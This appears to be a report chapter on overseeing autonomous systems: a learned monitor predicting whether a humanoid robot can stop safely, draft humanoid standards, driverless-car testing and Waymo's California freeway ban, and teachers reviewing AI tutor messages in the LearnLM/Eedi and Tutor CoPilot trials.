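### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot that could predict when a stop would fail might avoid those situations or stop before reaching them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to make this prediction for a Unitree G1. The robot took an object from a cart on a conveyor, walked to another area and released it. If somebody triggered a stop, a fixed routine called the fallback controller tried to bring the robot to a standing pose.

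The network estimates one probability for each state of the robot, meaning its position, posture and movement at a given instant:

**stoppability = the chance that, if the stop starts now, the robot reaches its standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint passing its limit**

If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the system treats the state as unsafe and can warn an operator or begin stopping the robot early.

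To learn this, the network needed thousands of examples of successful and failed stops. Producing them on a real robot would have been slow and would have broken the robot. Sun and colleagues instead recorded the robot doing its normal task, loaded individual moments from those recordings into a simulator and started the fallback controller from each one. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached the standing pose without an accident, and unsafe if it did not. During the recordings, an augmented-reality headset placed a virtual workspace around the real robot, so it could not hit a real conveyor.

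Most moments in a normal task are easy to classify, so the researchers concentrated on the parts where the network was making mistakes. With about 7,300 labelled moments, this method recognised 88 per cent of unsafe states in simulation. Sampling at regular intervals recognised 78 per cent with a similar number of moments, and needed about 12,600 to reach 89 per cent.

The most important error is a false-safe prediction, in which the network classifies an unsafe state as one in which the robot can be stopped safely. The results below come from separately trained versions of the network.

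| Test | False-safe predictions, share of unsafe states | False alarms, share of safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal conditions | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Simulation, high floor friction | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| Recordings from the real robot | 5.9% | 30.0% |

High friction caused trouble because a foot that grips the floor too well cannot slide a little as the robot brakes. The robot then tips over the edge of its foot, a kind of failure the network had not learned to recognise. A factory could create the same problem by laying a new rubber mat.

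False alarms would be a practical problem. About 35 per cent of the training examples from the real robot were unsafe. If the same share held in operation, the network would flag more than half of all moments, and over a third of those warnings would be wrong. Operators who get that many warnings may start to ignore them, much as developers do with permission prompts.

The real-robot test used five recorded runs that the network had not seen, but the correct answers appear to have come from simulated stops, as they did in training. The test therefore shows whether the network can predict the simulator's results for real movements, but not whether those results match what the real robot would do.

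In most of the unsafe moments, the robot's arms hit something while its legs were still, usually as it picked up or put down the object. The network rated steady walking as safe. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence about avoiding the conveyor than about surviving a stop in mid-step, the case that most worries Ding and colleagues.

### Why the prediction is not a certificate

For a protective function in constant use, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, counting hardware and software faults as well as wrong predictions. Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2 if it recognises more than 99 per cent of unsafe states, but this confuses the failure rate with the share of unsafe states that the network recognises in a test set.

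If the robot enters an unsafe state once a minute, for example, and the network misses 0.6 per cent of these states, it misses about one every three hours. This is not the accident rate, because a miss can hurt someone only if the robot has to stop at that moment. Working out the accident rate would require knowing how often the robot has to stop, how often a failed stop leads to the robot hitting someone, and how often the computer itself fails, and Sun and colleagues measured none of these.

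The estimate is also specific to one stopping routine, one task and one workspace. A software update that changes how the robot brakes could make the old predictions wrong without visible signs. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, take the more cautious view that such a monitor can reduce the risk but can't provide the evidence for certification.

The monitor is still useful to designers. It showed that stopping beside the conveyor was the main problem, which they might solve by moving the conveyor or changing the path of the robot's arms. Sun and colleagues also suggest a second routine that would first move the robot to a place where it can stop, for example by having it step back from the conveyor. For now, the monitor is meant to alert a human operator, though Sun told CMU that a robot could eventually use it to avoid such situations.

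### The standard under development

Existing rules leave a gap for industrial robots that move around and have to balance. In the proposal for ISO 25785-1, ISO explained that its standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, while its standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. The new standard will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels.

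ISO 25785 was a working draft in ISO's programme in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means it was open to comments from the responsible committee's members. It still needs a wider enquiry and approval before publication. Work on adopting it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785*. In August, Ding and colleagues still had no humanoid standard to assess their cell against.

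Part 1 covers the robot itself and applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned Part 2 will cover fitting the robot into a particular workplace, including much of what went wrong with the distances in the Siemens cell. China may move faster. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. These are plans to write standards, so a factory that installs a humanoid now cannot follow them.

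### The order in which to design and test a stop

Until a standard exists, a factory has to make its own case that the robot will stop safely. The order of the steps matters because each depends on the one before, and it is expensive to discover after installation that the robot's cell is too small.

1. **Ask whether the job needs a balancing robot.** If a fixed arm can move the parts, a power cut will stop it and certified equipment already exists. If only a humanoid will do, plan to keep people out of its reach from the start.
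2. **Choose where each stop should end.** Go through the task and decide what the robot should do if it has to stop while walking, carrying a part or reaching over the conveyor. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls these approved exit states. Include what happens to the part in its hand and how somebody will support the robot before turning it off.
3. **Choose what triggers the stop.** The curtain or a locked gate should be the main protection, with the emergency button as a backup and a watchdog for lost connections. Check the rating of each device against the level that the risk assessment requires.
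4. **Measure the stopping time on a harness, with nobody nearby.** Trigger stops at random moments so that some fall in mid-step. Repeat them at the highest permitted speed, with the heaviest load and on the actual factory floor. Record falls and collisions as well as times.
5. **Calculate the distance from the slowest stop.** Use the watchdog limit, add the robot's own speed, and allow separately for the space it could hit if it fell. If the result doesn't fit the cell, slow the robot down, move the curtain or enclose the cell completely.
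6. **Break things on purpose.** Cut the radio link, as Ding and colleagues did, and then go further by freezing the balancing software, blocking a sensor and running the battery low. Some of these tests will probably end in a fall, which shows what the barriers have to withstand.
7. **Test the finished cell, including the restart.** Interrupt the curtain at several points and press every emergency button. Confirm that the robot stays stopped until somebody has checked the area and reset it.
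8. **Repeat the tests after any change that could affect a stop.** That includes new balancing software, a heavier part, a different floor surface or a conveyor in a new position. Keep the physical barriers in place while the robot's reaction has no established failure rate.

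## Testing a robot before release and supervising it from a distance

Much of a robot's oversight has to happen before it works near people, because it can injure someone before anyone has time to react. A company that releases faulty code to 1 per cent of its customers can usually restore the old version, but restoring a robot's old software doesn't undo an injury. Developers have to test how the robot stops, work out what else could go wrong, try it in simulation and on a closed site, limit where it may operate and expand its use in stages.

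Driverless cars are the best-documented case. They are robots that move at speed among strangers, and US companies must report their crashes. Research on humanoids covers rules and standards much less. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

### Hazard analysis

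A hazard analysis lists the ways a robot could hurt someone, what might cause each one, and what protects against it. Engineers usually rank the hazards by likelihood and severity and deal with the worst first. For the humanoid in the factory cell, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Protection | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls onto someone outside the cell | Oil on the floor, a software crash | A solid barrier | Fall tests with the heaviest load |
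| It grips a hand instead of a part | The vision system mistakes a glove for a part | A locked gate, a limit on grip force | Trials with gloved dummy hands |
| It starts moving while a technician is inside | A colleague resets the cell without looking | A lock that only the technician can remove | Attempts to restart the robot with the lock on |

California requires driverless car companies to describe a broader document called a safety case. *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of injury. It has to cover faults, cyberattacks, the risks of machine learning, and harm that occurs when everything works as designed. The DMV does not prescribe a method because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, no single overarching safety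 standard exists for automated driving.

Some hazards are very hard to foresee. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which a diagnostic check could misread as the car being in the wrong place. The check caused the driving system to shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

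### Simulation and what it misses

In a simulation, engineers run the robot's control software in a virtual world. They can repeat a near miss a thousand times, varying the speed or floor surface, without hurting anyone. The robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in a driver's place. Waymo reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

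A simulator contains only the physics and objects that engineers build into it. If Sun and colleagues had simulated only a normal floor, for example, they would not have discovered that their stopping monitor did much worse on a high-friction one.

To check a simulator, engineers have to trigger the same stops on the real robot and compare the results, which Sun and colleagues do not seem to have done. If a simulator predicted that the robot would stop in 1.0 second and the real robot took 1.3 seconds, as in the slowest of Ding and colleagues' trials, a light curtain placed using the simulated time would be 48 centimetres too close to the robot.

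Robots that use a learned model are harder to test than robots with fixed motions. An arm that repeats one programmed path passes through the same positions every time, so engineers can measure the path and put a fence outside it. A learned model computes each movement from camera images and other sensor readings. A shadow or a badly stacked box could produce a movement nobody has seen before, and engineers cannot test every possible image. Retraining the model to fix one mistake may change its behaviour elsewhere, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as the one it failed.

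Engineers can reduce the problem by putting a simpler controller between the model and the motors. If that controller caps speed and grip force regardless of the model's output, they can test the caps much as they would on a conventional machine. This works less well for balance, because a humanoid can fall over without exceeding either cap.

### From a closed site to public roads

Each robot needs a defined set of conditions in which it may work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. In driverless cars, this is called the operational design domain. For the factory humanoid, it might be a dry concrete floor, parts under five kilograms and nobody else in the cell. California lets companies expand in four steps, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises along with the mileage requirements:

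1. **Closed site.** The company tests the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble its intended domain as closely as practicable.
2. **Public roads with a test driver.** Someone sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over at once. A car or other light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles, and a heavy truck 500,000.
3. **Public roads without a driver.** The vehicle must complete the same distance again.
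4. **Commercial service.** The company can apply to carry paying passengers within the approved domain.

A factory could test a humanoid in similar stages, starting with the robot on a support harness, then moving it to an empty cell, and then running one fenced cell for several weeks before installing more. If the domain changes, the factory should repeat these stages and the stopping tests.

What companies measure at each step also matters. California used to count disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode during testing. The state's DMV dropped this measure because it included routine and precautionary takeovers and revealed little about safety. It could also encourage companies to tell test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would improve their figures. Companies now report system failures, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic lanes instead.

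### What accident-free miles can prove

A clean test record provides weaker evidence than it might seem to. Suppose crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is:

**chance of no crashes = e^(−rn)**

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. If a car has driven n miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on its crash rate is therefore:

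**r ≈ 3/n**

If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have less than a 5 per cent chance. The table applies the bound to California's minimum test distance and to three areas where Waymo has had no crashes with serious injuries.

| Record | Miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test phase with no injury crashes | 50,000 | 60 | 3.77 |
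| Atlanta, no serious-injury crashes | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin, no serious-injury crashes | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles, no serious-injury crashes | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |

If a car injured people ten times as often as human drivers do, it would still have about a 15 per cent chance of completing a 50,000-mile phase without an injury. Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious injury are too few to show that it causes fewer serious injuries there than human drivers would.

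Deaths are rarer still. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one death per 80 million miles. A company would need 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 24 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles.

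Strictly speaking, the mile count also restarts whenever the software changes enough to affect safety. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because a billion simulated miles without a death show only that deaths are rare in the simulator.

The same formula applies to robots, with hours in place of miles. SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show that its robots meet this limit, a factory would need three million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a single robot. Testing before release can expose a dangerous robot, but it cannot prove that a robot is very safe, so the company also has to rely on the engineering evidence in its safety case and on close monitoring while the fleet is small.

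### How remote staff help a driverless car

People can help a driverless car from a distance. The California DMV distinguishes between a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote assistants help the company's cars. For example, a car that reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones can send an assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant looks at the car's live camera feeds and a 3D view of its surroundings, then answers. In the most complex cases, the assistant can propose a path. The car remains in control and combines the answer with what its sensors detect.

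Waymo's remote agents do not continuously watch its cars, and the cars can reject their advice, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). A separate US team handles crashes and is the only team that could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which is based on answers from seven companies.

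Remote assistance has two weaknesses. A car can follow bad advice, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and nothing prompts a request if the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

### What delay and staffing allow

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a safe limit for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds.

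The time a person needs to understand the scene matters more than the network delay. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 15 metres during a half-second round trip to an overseas centre. If the person there takes another ten seconds to look and answer, the car travels about 300 metres in all. Remote advice therefore cannot prevent a crash at speed. It works when the car can slow down or wait safely, for example in front of a row of cones. Similarly, a remote operator could help a humanoid robot that has paused over an unfamiliar part, but could not react in time to stop one from falling.

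Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one agent for every 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress. If each request took a minute, Waymo's agents could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot judge how much spare capacity the companies have.

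Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because many cars can need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. If 500 cars each needed a minute of help at the same moment, 70 agents would take about seven minutes to reach the last one. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

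### Waymo's freeway restriction

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

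The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Under its rules, this means that a severe injury is substantially likely unless the state acts before it can finish investigating, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Waymo says that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the earlier restrictions and corrective actions had not solved the problem. Waymo will remain barred from freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

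Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, its second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to run on city streets.

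Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a company's whole permit. When cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. The new rules let the DMV restrict a company by road type, weather, hours or fleet size, so it can bar the company's cars from freeways without interrupting its city service.

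### Why the crash record and the restriction are compatible

Waymo has analysed its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance.

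Waymo is assessing its own product, but independent researchers reached a similar result with earlier data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The study still relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and other companies do not publish theirs. The institute's president warned that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

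Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on city streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone has no effect on the result. Even if one of the three cars on Route 101 had injured a worker, the reduction would still have been 82 per cent. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a serious fault that appears only in rare situations. Waymo's average also combines many versions of the software, including some that the company no longer uses.

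The crash record is a good reason for a regulator to let the city service continue. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February. Judging by the crash rates, people driving those miles would have had about 12 more injury crashes a week. The real difference would be smaller, because some of those miles are empty trips between passengers. The construction incidents are a good reason to restrict freeway driving, because the fault came back after an attempted fix. Road workers would bear much of the freeway risk, and fewer crashes in the city don't protect them from it.

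Before lifting the ban, the DMV could learn more from counting encounters with closures than miles driven. A million miles on open freeway show little about how a car behaves at a line of cones. If Waymo's cars handled 300 varied closures correctly, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent per closure. A 1 per cent failure rate would still be too high for a fleet that passes closures every day, but Waymo could stage thousands more on a closed site, where no workers would be at risk.

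## Placing a teacher between an AI tutor and a student

A driverless car can often slow down or stop while waiting for a remote assistant's advice. A pupil chatting with an AI tutor can also wait a few seconds, which gives a person time to read the reply before the pupil sees it. How useful this review is depends on what kinds of errors the replies tend to contain and how many pupils are waiting.

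### What a safety filter misses

A safety filter, which is software that blocks harmful content such as insults or sexual material, would let most bad tutoring through. Suppose a pupil works out 2r² − 4r when r = −2 and gets 0 instead of 16 because they took −4 × −2 to be −8. The AI tutor could reply with the full working, which is correct and polite but leaves the pupil nothing to do. It could point out the sign error before the pupil has had a chance to find it. Or it could ask a fifth patient question when the pupil understood after the second and wants to move on.

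A mediating teacher has to judge how a reply will affect a particular pupil at that moment. In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger in AI tutoring is a quiet loss of learning. A tutor may reveal too much, reinforce a misconception, or stop breaking the problem into manageable steps. They tested language models as tutors in maths, physics and chemistry, and found that the rate of teaching failures rose from 17.7 per cent in single replies to 77.8 per cent in longer conversations. A school that tests a tutor one question at a time could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will teach pupils.

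### Three places to put the teacher

A human tutor can approve each message the AI drafts, the AI can advise a tutor who writes the messages, or a teacher can direct how a whole class uses the AI.

| | Tutor approves each message | AI advises the tutor | Teacher directs the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes to the pupil | The AI, with the tutor's edits | The tutor, with or without a suggestion | The AI |
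| What happens if the person stops paying attention | Poor drafts go out with a click | The pupil gets the tutor's unaided message | The AI carries on by itself |
| What limits the number of pupils | How fast the tutor can read and judge | How fast the tutor can write | How many pupils the teacher can follow up |

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a 2026 brief from NSSA, a Stanford programme on tutoring, ranks AI tutoring arrangements by how much human contact they keep. There is less evidence for arrangements with less contact. NSSA thinks a human tutor with AI support could be as effective as ordinary tutoring, but considers the effect of AI-led tutoring with a human overseer unproven.

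### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested message-by-message approval with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a family of Google models trained for teaching. Eedi is a maths platform with multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer matches a common misconception.

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then showed the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a tutor supervising. The same pupil could have both kinds of chat, so differences between pupils affect the comparison less.

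Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they read every draft and could send it, edit it or replace it. They were supposed to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

LearnLM's instructions also required it to ask short questions that would help pupils find their own mistake, and never to give them the answer. The pupils therefore had both these prewritten instructions and a live teacher between them and the AI tutor.

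The table gives success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance. The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when retrying the question | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] |
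| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] |

The last row is the most interesting because it shows how pupils did on a new problem. Those helped by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those helped by human tutors alone, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent chance that LearnLM was better. This is promising, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Pupils got the new problem on the same day as the help, so the result cannot show what they remembered a week later.

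Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than the hints at getting pupils to correct a mistake, but the size of the advantage is more uncertain than the narrow intervals indicate. When a pupil cancelled a chat before it began, the researchers counted it as a hint, and pupils who cancel may be less interested in the maths. The researchers also seem to have treated repeated attempts by the same pupil as separate evidence after adjusting for earlier performance.

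### What the tutors changed

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4 per cent) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. In about 73 of those, they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or swap an emoji. Counting these as unchanged raises the share to 76.4 per cent.

Eedi's November 2025 announcement, which Business Wire also carried, put the same figure at 82.3 per cent. This looks like an arithmetic slip. One-character changes made up 5.5 per cent of the 926 edited drafts and two-character changes 2.4 per cent, and adding both to 74.4 gives 82.3. As a share of all drafts, however, those changes come to only 2 per cent, so the right figure is 76.4 per cent.

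The researchers also had an AI model sort the edits by their main purpose, and two expert tutors checked the results.

| Reason for the edit | Share of edits | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing, usually to let a pupil move on | 44.3% | 11% |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | 9% |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 5% |

In one of the pacing edits, the pupil had already chosen the right answer. LearnLM's draft confirmed it and then asked the pupil to explain "in your own words why option A is correct". The tutor kept the confirmation but replaced the question with the explanation that, after subtracting 3, you have to multiply the whole expression p − 3 by 4.

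The edit spared the pupil a question they may have found tedious, but it also supplied the reasoning that the question was meant to draw out, so nobody would find out if the pupil had guessed. All five tutors whom the researchers interviewed said that LearnLM's questions exasperated pupils, so asking another one risked frustrating this pupil. The trial did not test whether edits like this helped pupils learn.

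Tutors made roughly 410 pacing edits, partly because of LearnLM's instructions. When a pupil had the right answer, the instructions allowed LearnLM either to send the pupil back to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case the pupil had guessed. A clearer rule might have made many of the edits unnecessary.

After the trial, the tutors checked the AI's drafts for harmful or false content. They found no harmful content, but five drafts (0.14 per cent) contained errors. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another switched to Chinese. The other three misstated details of the conversation, such as which answer the pupil had picked. In all five cases, the supervising tutor had corrected the draft before sending it.

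That perfect record may come from how the audit worked. In its announcement, Eedi calls it a full audit of all messages, but in a fuller account, the LearnLM Team says that tutors reviewed the edits and rewrites. If a tutor missed an error in a draft, that draft would be among the 2,691 that went out unchanged. The five errors are therefore probably only those that tutors caught, and the number they missed is unknown.

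The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing the highest common factor from 2 to 3 took one character, so that draft counts towards the 76.4 per cent that needed little or no editing.

### What an approval rate shows

Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* presents the 76.4 per cent figure as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial cannot show that, because no pupil received LearnLM's messages without a tutor's approval.

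An approval rate depends on the share of drafts that are poor (b), the share of poor drafts that tutors change (q, their catch rate) and the share of good drafts that they change (f).

**approval rate = 1 − b × q − (1 − b) × f**

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented figures show.

| | Poor drafts (b) | Poor drafts changed (q) | Good drafts changed (f) | Approval rate | Poor drafts sent, share of all drafts |
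|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive tutors | 25% | 90% | 1.5% | 76.4% | 2.5% |
| Inattentive tutors | 45% | 50% | 2% | 76.4% | 22.5% |
| Good drafts, fussy tutors | 5% | 92% | 20% | 76.4% | 0.4% |

The tutors in the trial changed a quarter of the drafts, with a median change of 59 characters, so they were not simply approving everything. But these figures don't show how many poor drafts they let through. The researchers could have estimated that by asking other teachers to rate a random sample of the approved drafts.

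Light editing can also accompany worse teaching. In a November 2026 evidence review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye that gave secondary teachers an AI tool. The teachers used it mainly to generate teaching materials, most of which they accepted with minimal revision. Their pupils became less motivated, and the pupils of below-median teachers scored lower, although the overall effect on scores was not significant. The trial did not establish that the light editing caused the harm, but the high acceptance rate clearly did not indicate success.

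Software can make careless approval harder. In *FeedbackWriter*, a system for commenting on undergraduates' work, the final comment box starts empty, so instructors at least have to decide to fill it rather than approve a finished draft with one click. They also have to review and confirm every message before it reaches a student. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) tested the system in a course with 354 students.

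The trial also can't isolate what the supervising tutors contributed to pupils' results. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an outside assessment that is favourable overall, points out that the supervisors removed LearnLM's errors, so the results don't show what effect those errors would have had. The supervisors also gave LearnLM's messages a check that the messages human tutors wrote alone didn't get. The 5.5-point advantage could come from LearnLM's questions, the extra check, both, or chance.

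Separating these would take another group of sessions in which LearnLM wrote to pupils unsupervised. The researchers had good reason to leave this group out, because they did not yet know how safe the drafts were. Now that the trial is finished, a closely watched unsupervised group would be easier to justify.

### When the tutor does the writing

Tutor CoPilot gives the AI a smaller role. A human tutor chats with the student and can click a button for help. The system then removes names from the last ten messages, sends them to a language model, and shows the tutor three possible replies based on different teaching strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

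Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* over about seven weeks in spring 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 students at schools in the southern United States. The students were mostly from low-income families and roughly 8 to 12 years old, younger than the pupils in the Eedi trial. The researchers randomly gave 388 tutors access to the tool, while the other 395 worked as usual. They measured success by whether students passed a short test of the topic at the end of the session.

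| Students of | Passed without the tool | Passed with access to it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% | 7 points |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% | 9 points |

The standard error of the overall gain was 1.5 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. This is firmer evidence of a benefit than the Eedi trial's comparison with human tutors, although the two gains measure different things and so can't be used to rank the tools. The study found no significant improvement in end-of-year maths scores, but these were a weak test of any lasting effect because most students had only a few sessions with tutors who had the tool.

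Tutors with access to the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10 per cent more often and gave less generic praise. But they seem to have used it in only about 29 per cent of their sessions, since the average gain was 4 points and Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 points in the sessions where tutors used it.

The low use points to a weakness of this arrangement. A tutor who doesn't notice that an explanation has failed has no reason to click the button. But an inattentive tutor can't pass on a poor suggestion without asking for it and choosing it.

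Lower-rated tutors gained most from Tutor CoPilot, but in Türkiye the pupils who lost out were those of weaker teachers. Walker and colleagues suggest that differences in the tools and the expertise needed to use them may explain this. Choosing among three short replies to one student's mistake is probably easier than judging a whole set of lesson materials. The Eedi results may not hold with less qualified supervisors, who may be worse at spotting a bad draft.

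### How many tutors a class needs

After the Eedi trial, six tutors were tested in a simulation in which six others played pupils and started a new chat every minute. A tutor could handle an average of 2.3 chats at once when working alone and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM. Supervised chats took longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, but supervision still raised a tutor's capacity by 16 per cent, from 35.4 to 41.2 chats an hour, and cut the cost per chat from about £1.00 to 86p.

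The number of tutors a class needs depends on how many pupils are chatting at once:

**average chats at once = chats per hour × minutes per chat ÷ 60**

The table applies this to a class of 30, with 5.1 minutes per chat, 3.5 chats per tutor and the £35.29 hourly rate used in the trial's cost estimate.

| Demand in a one-hour lesson | Average chats at once | Tutors needed | Tutor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
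| One chat per pupil | 2.6 | 1 | £35 |
| Two chats per pupil | 5.1 | 2 | £71 |
| Four chats per pupil | 10.2 | 3 | £106 |
| Every pupil chatting throughout | 30 | 9 | £318 |

The second row is probably closest to an ordinary lesson. In the trial, classes used Eedi for an hour a week, and the platform started 971 chats with the 74 pupils in the tutoring group, or nearly two per pupil per week.

The simulation added chats until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a pupil waiting for more than a minute, so a tutor handling 3.5 chats at once has no spare capacity. A typical chat had about eight turns. If each turn needed a decision, a tutor at full capacity would have 11 seconds to read the pupil's message, judge the draft and fix it. Demand also comes in bursts. If ten pupils get the same hard question wrong within a minute, two tutors can take seven of them and the other three have to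 wait.

A single human tutor can't feasibly approve every message once there are about 40 chats an hour, or when more than three or four pupils need help at once. A classroom teacher would reach that point much sooner, because they must also explain the topic and keep order. Approval remains practical at higher volumes when nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, as with comments on written homework.

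### Directing use across a class

Beyond that point, the teacher has to let the AI write to pupils directly and rely on setting rules before the lesson, helping in person during it, and reviewing a selection of transcripts afterwards.

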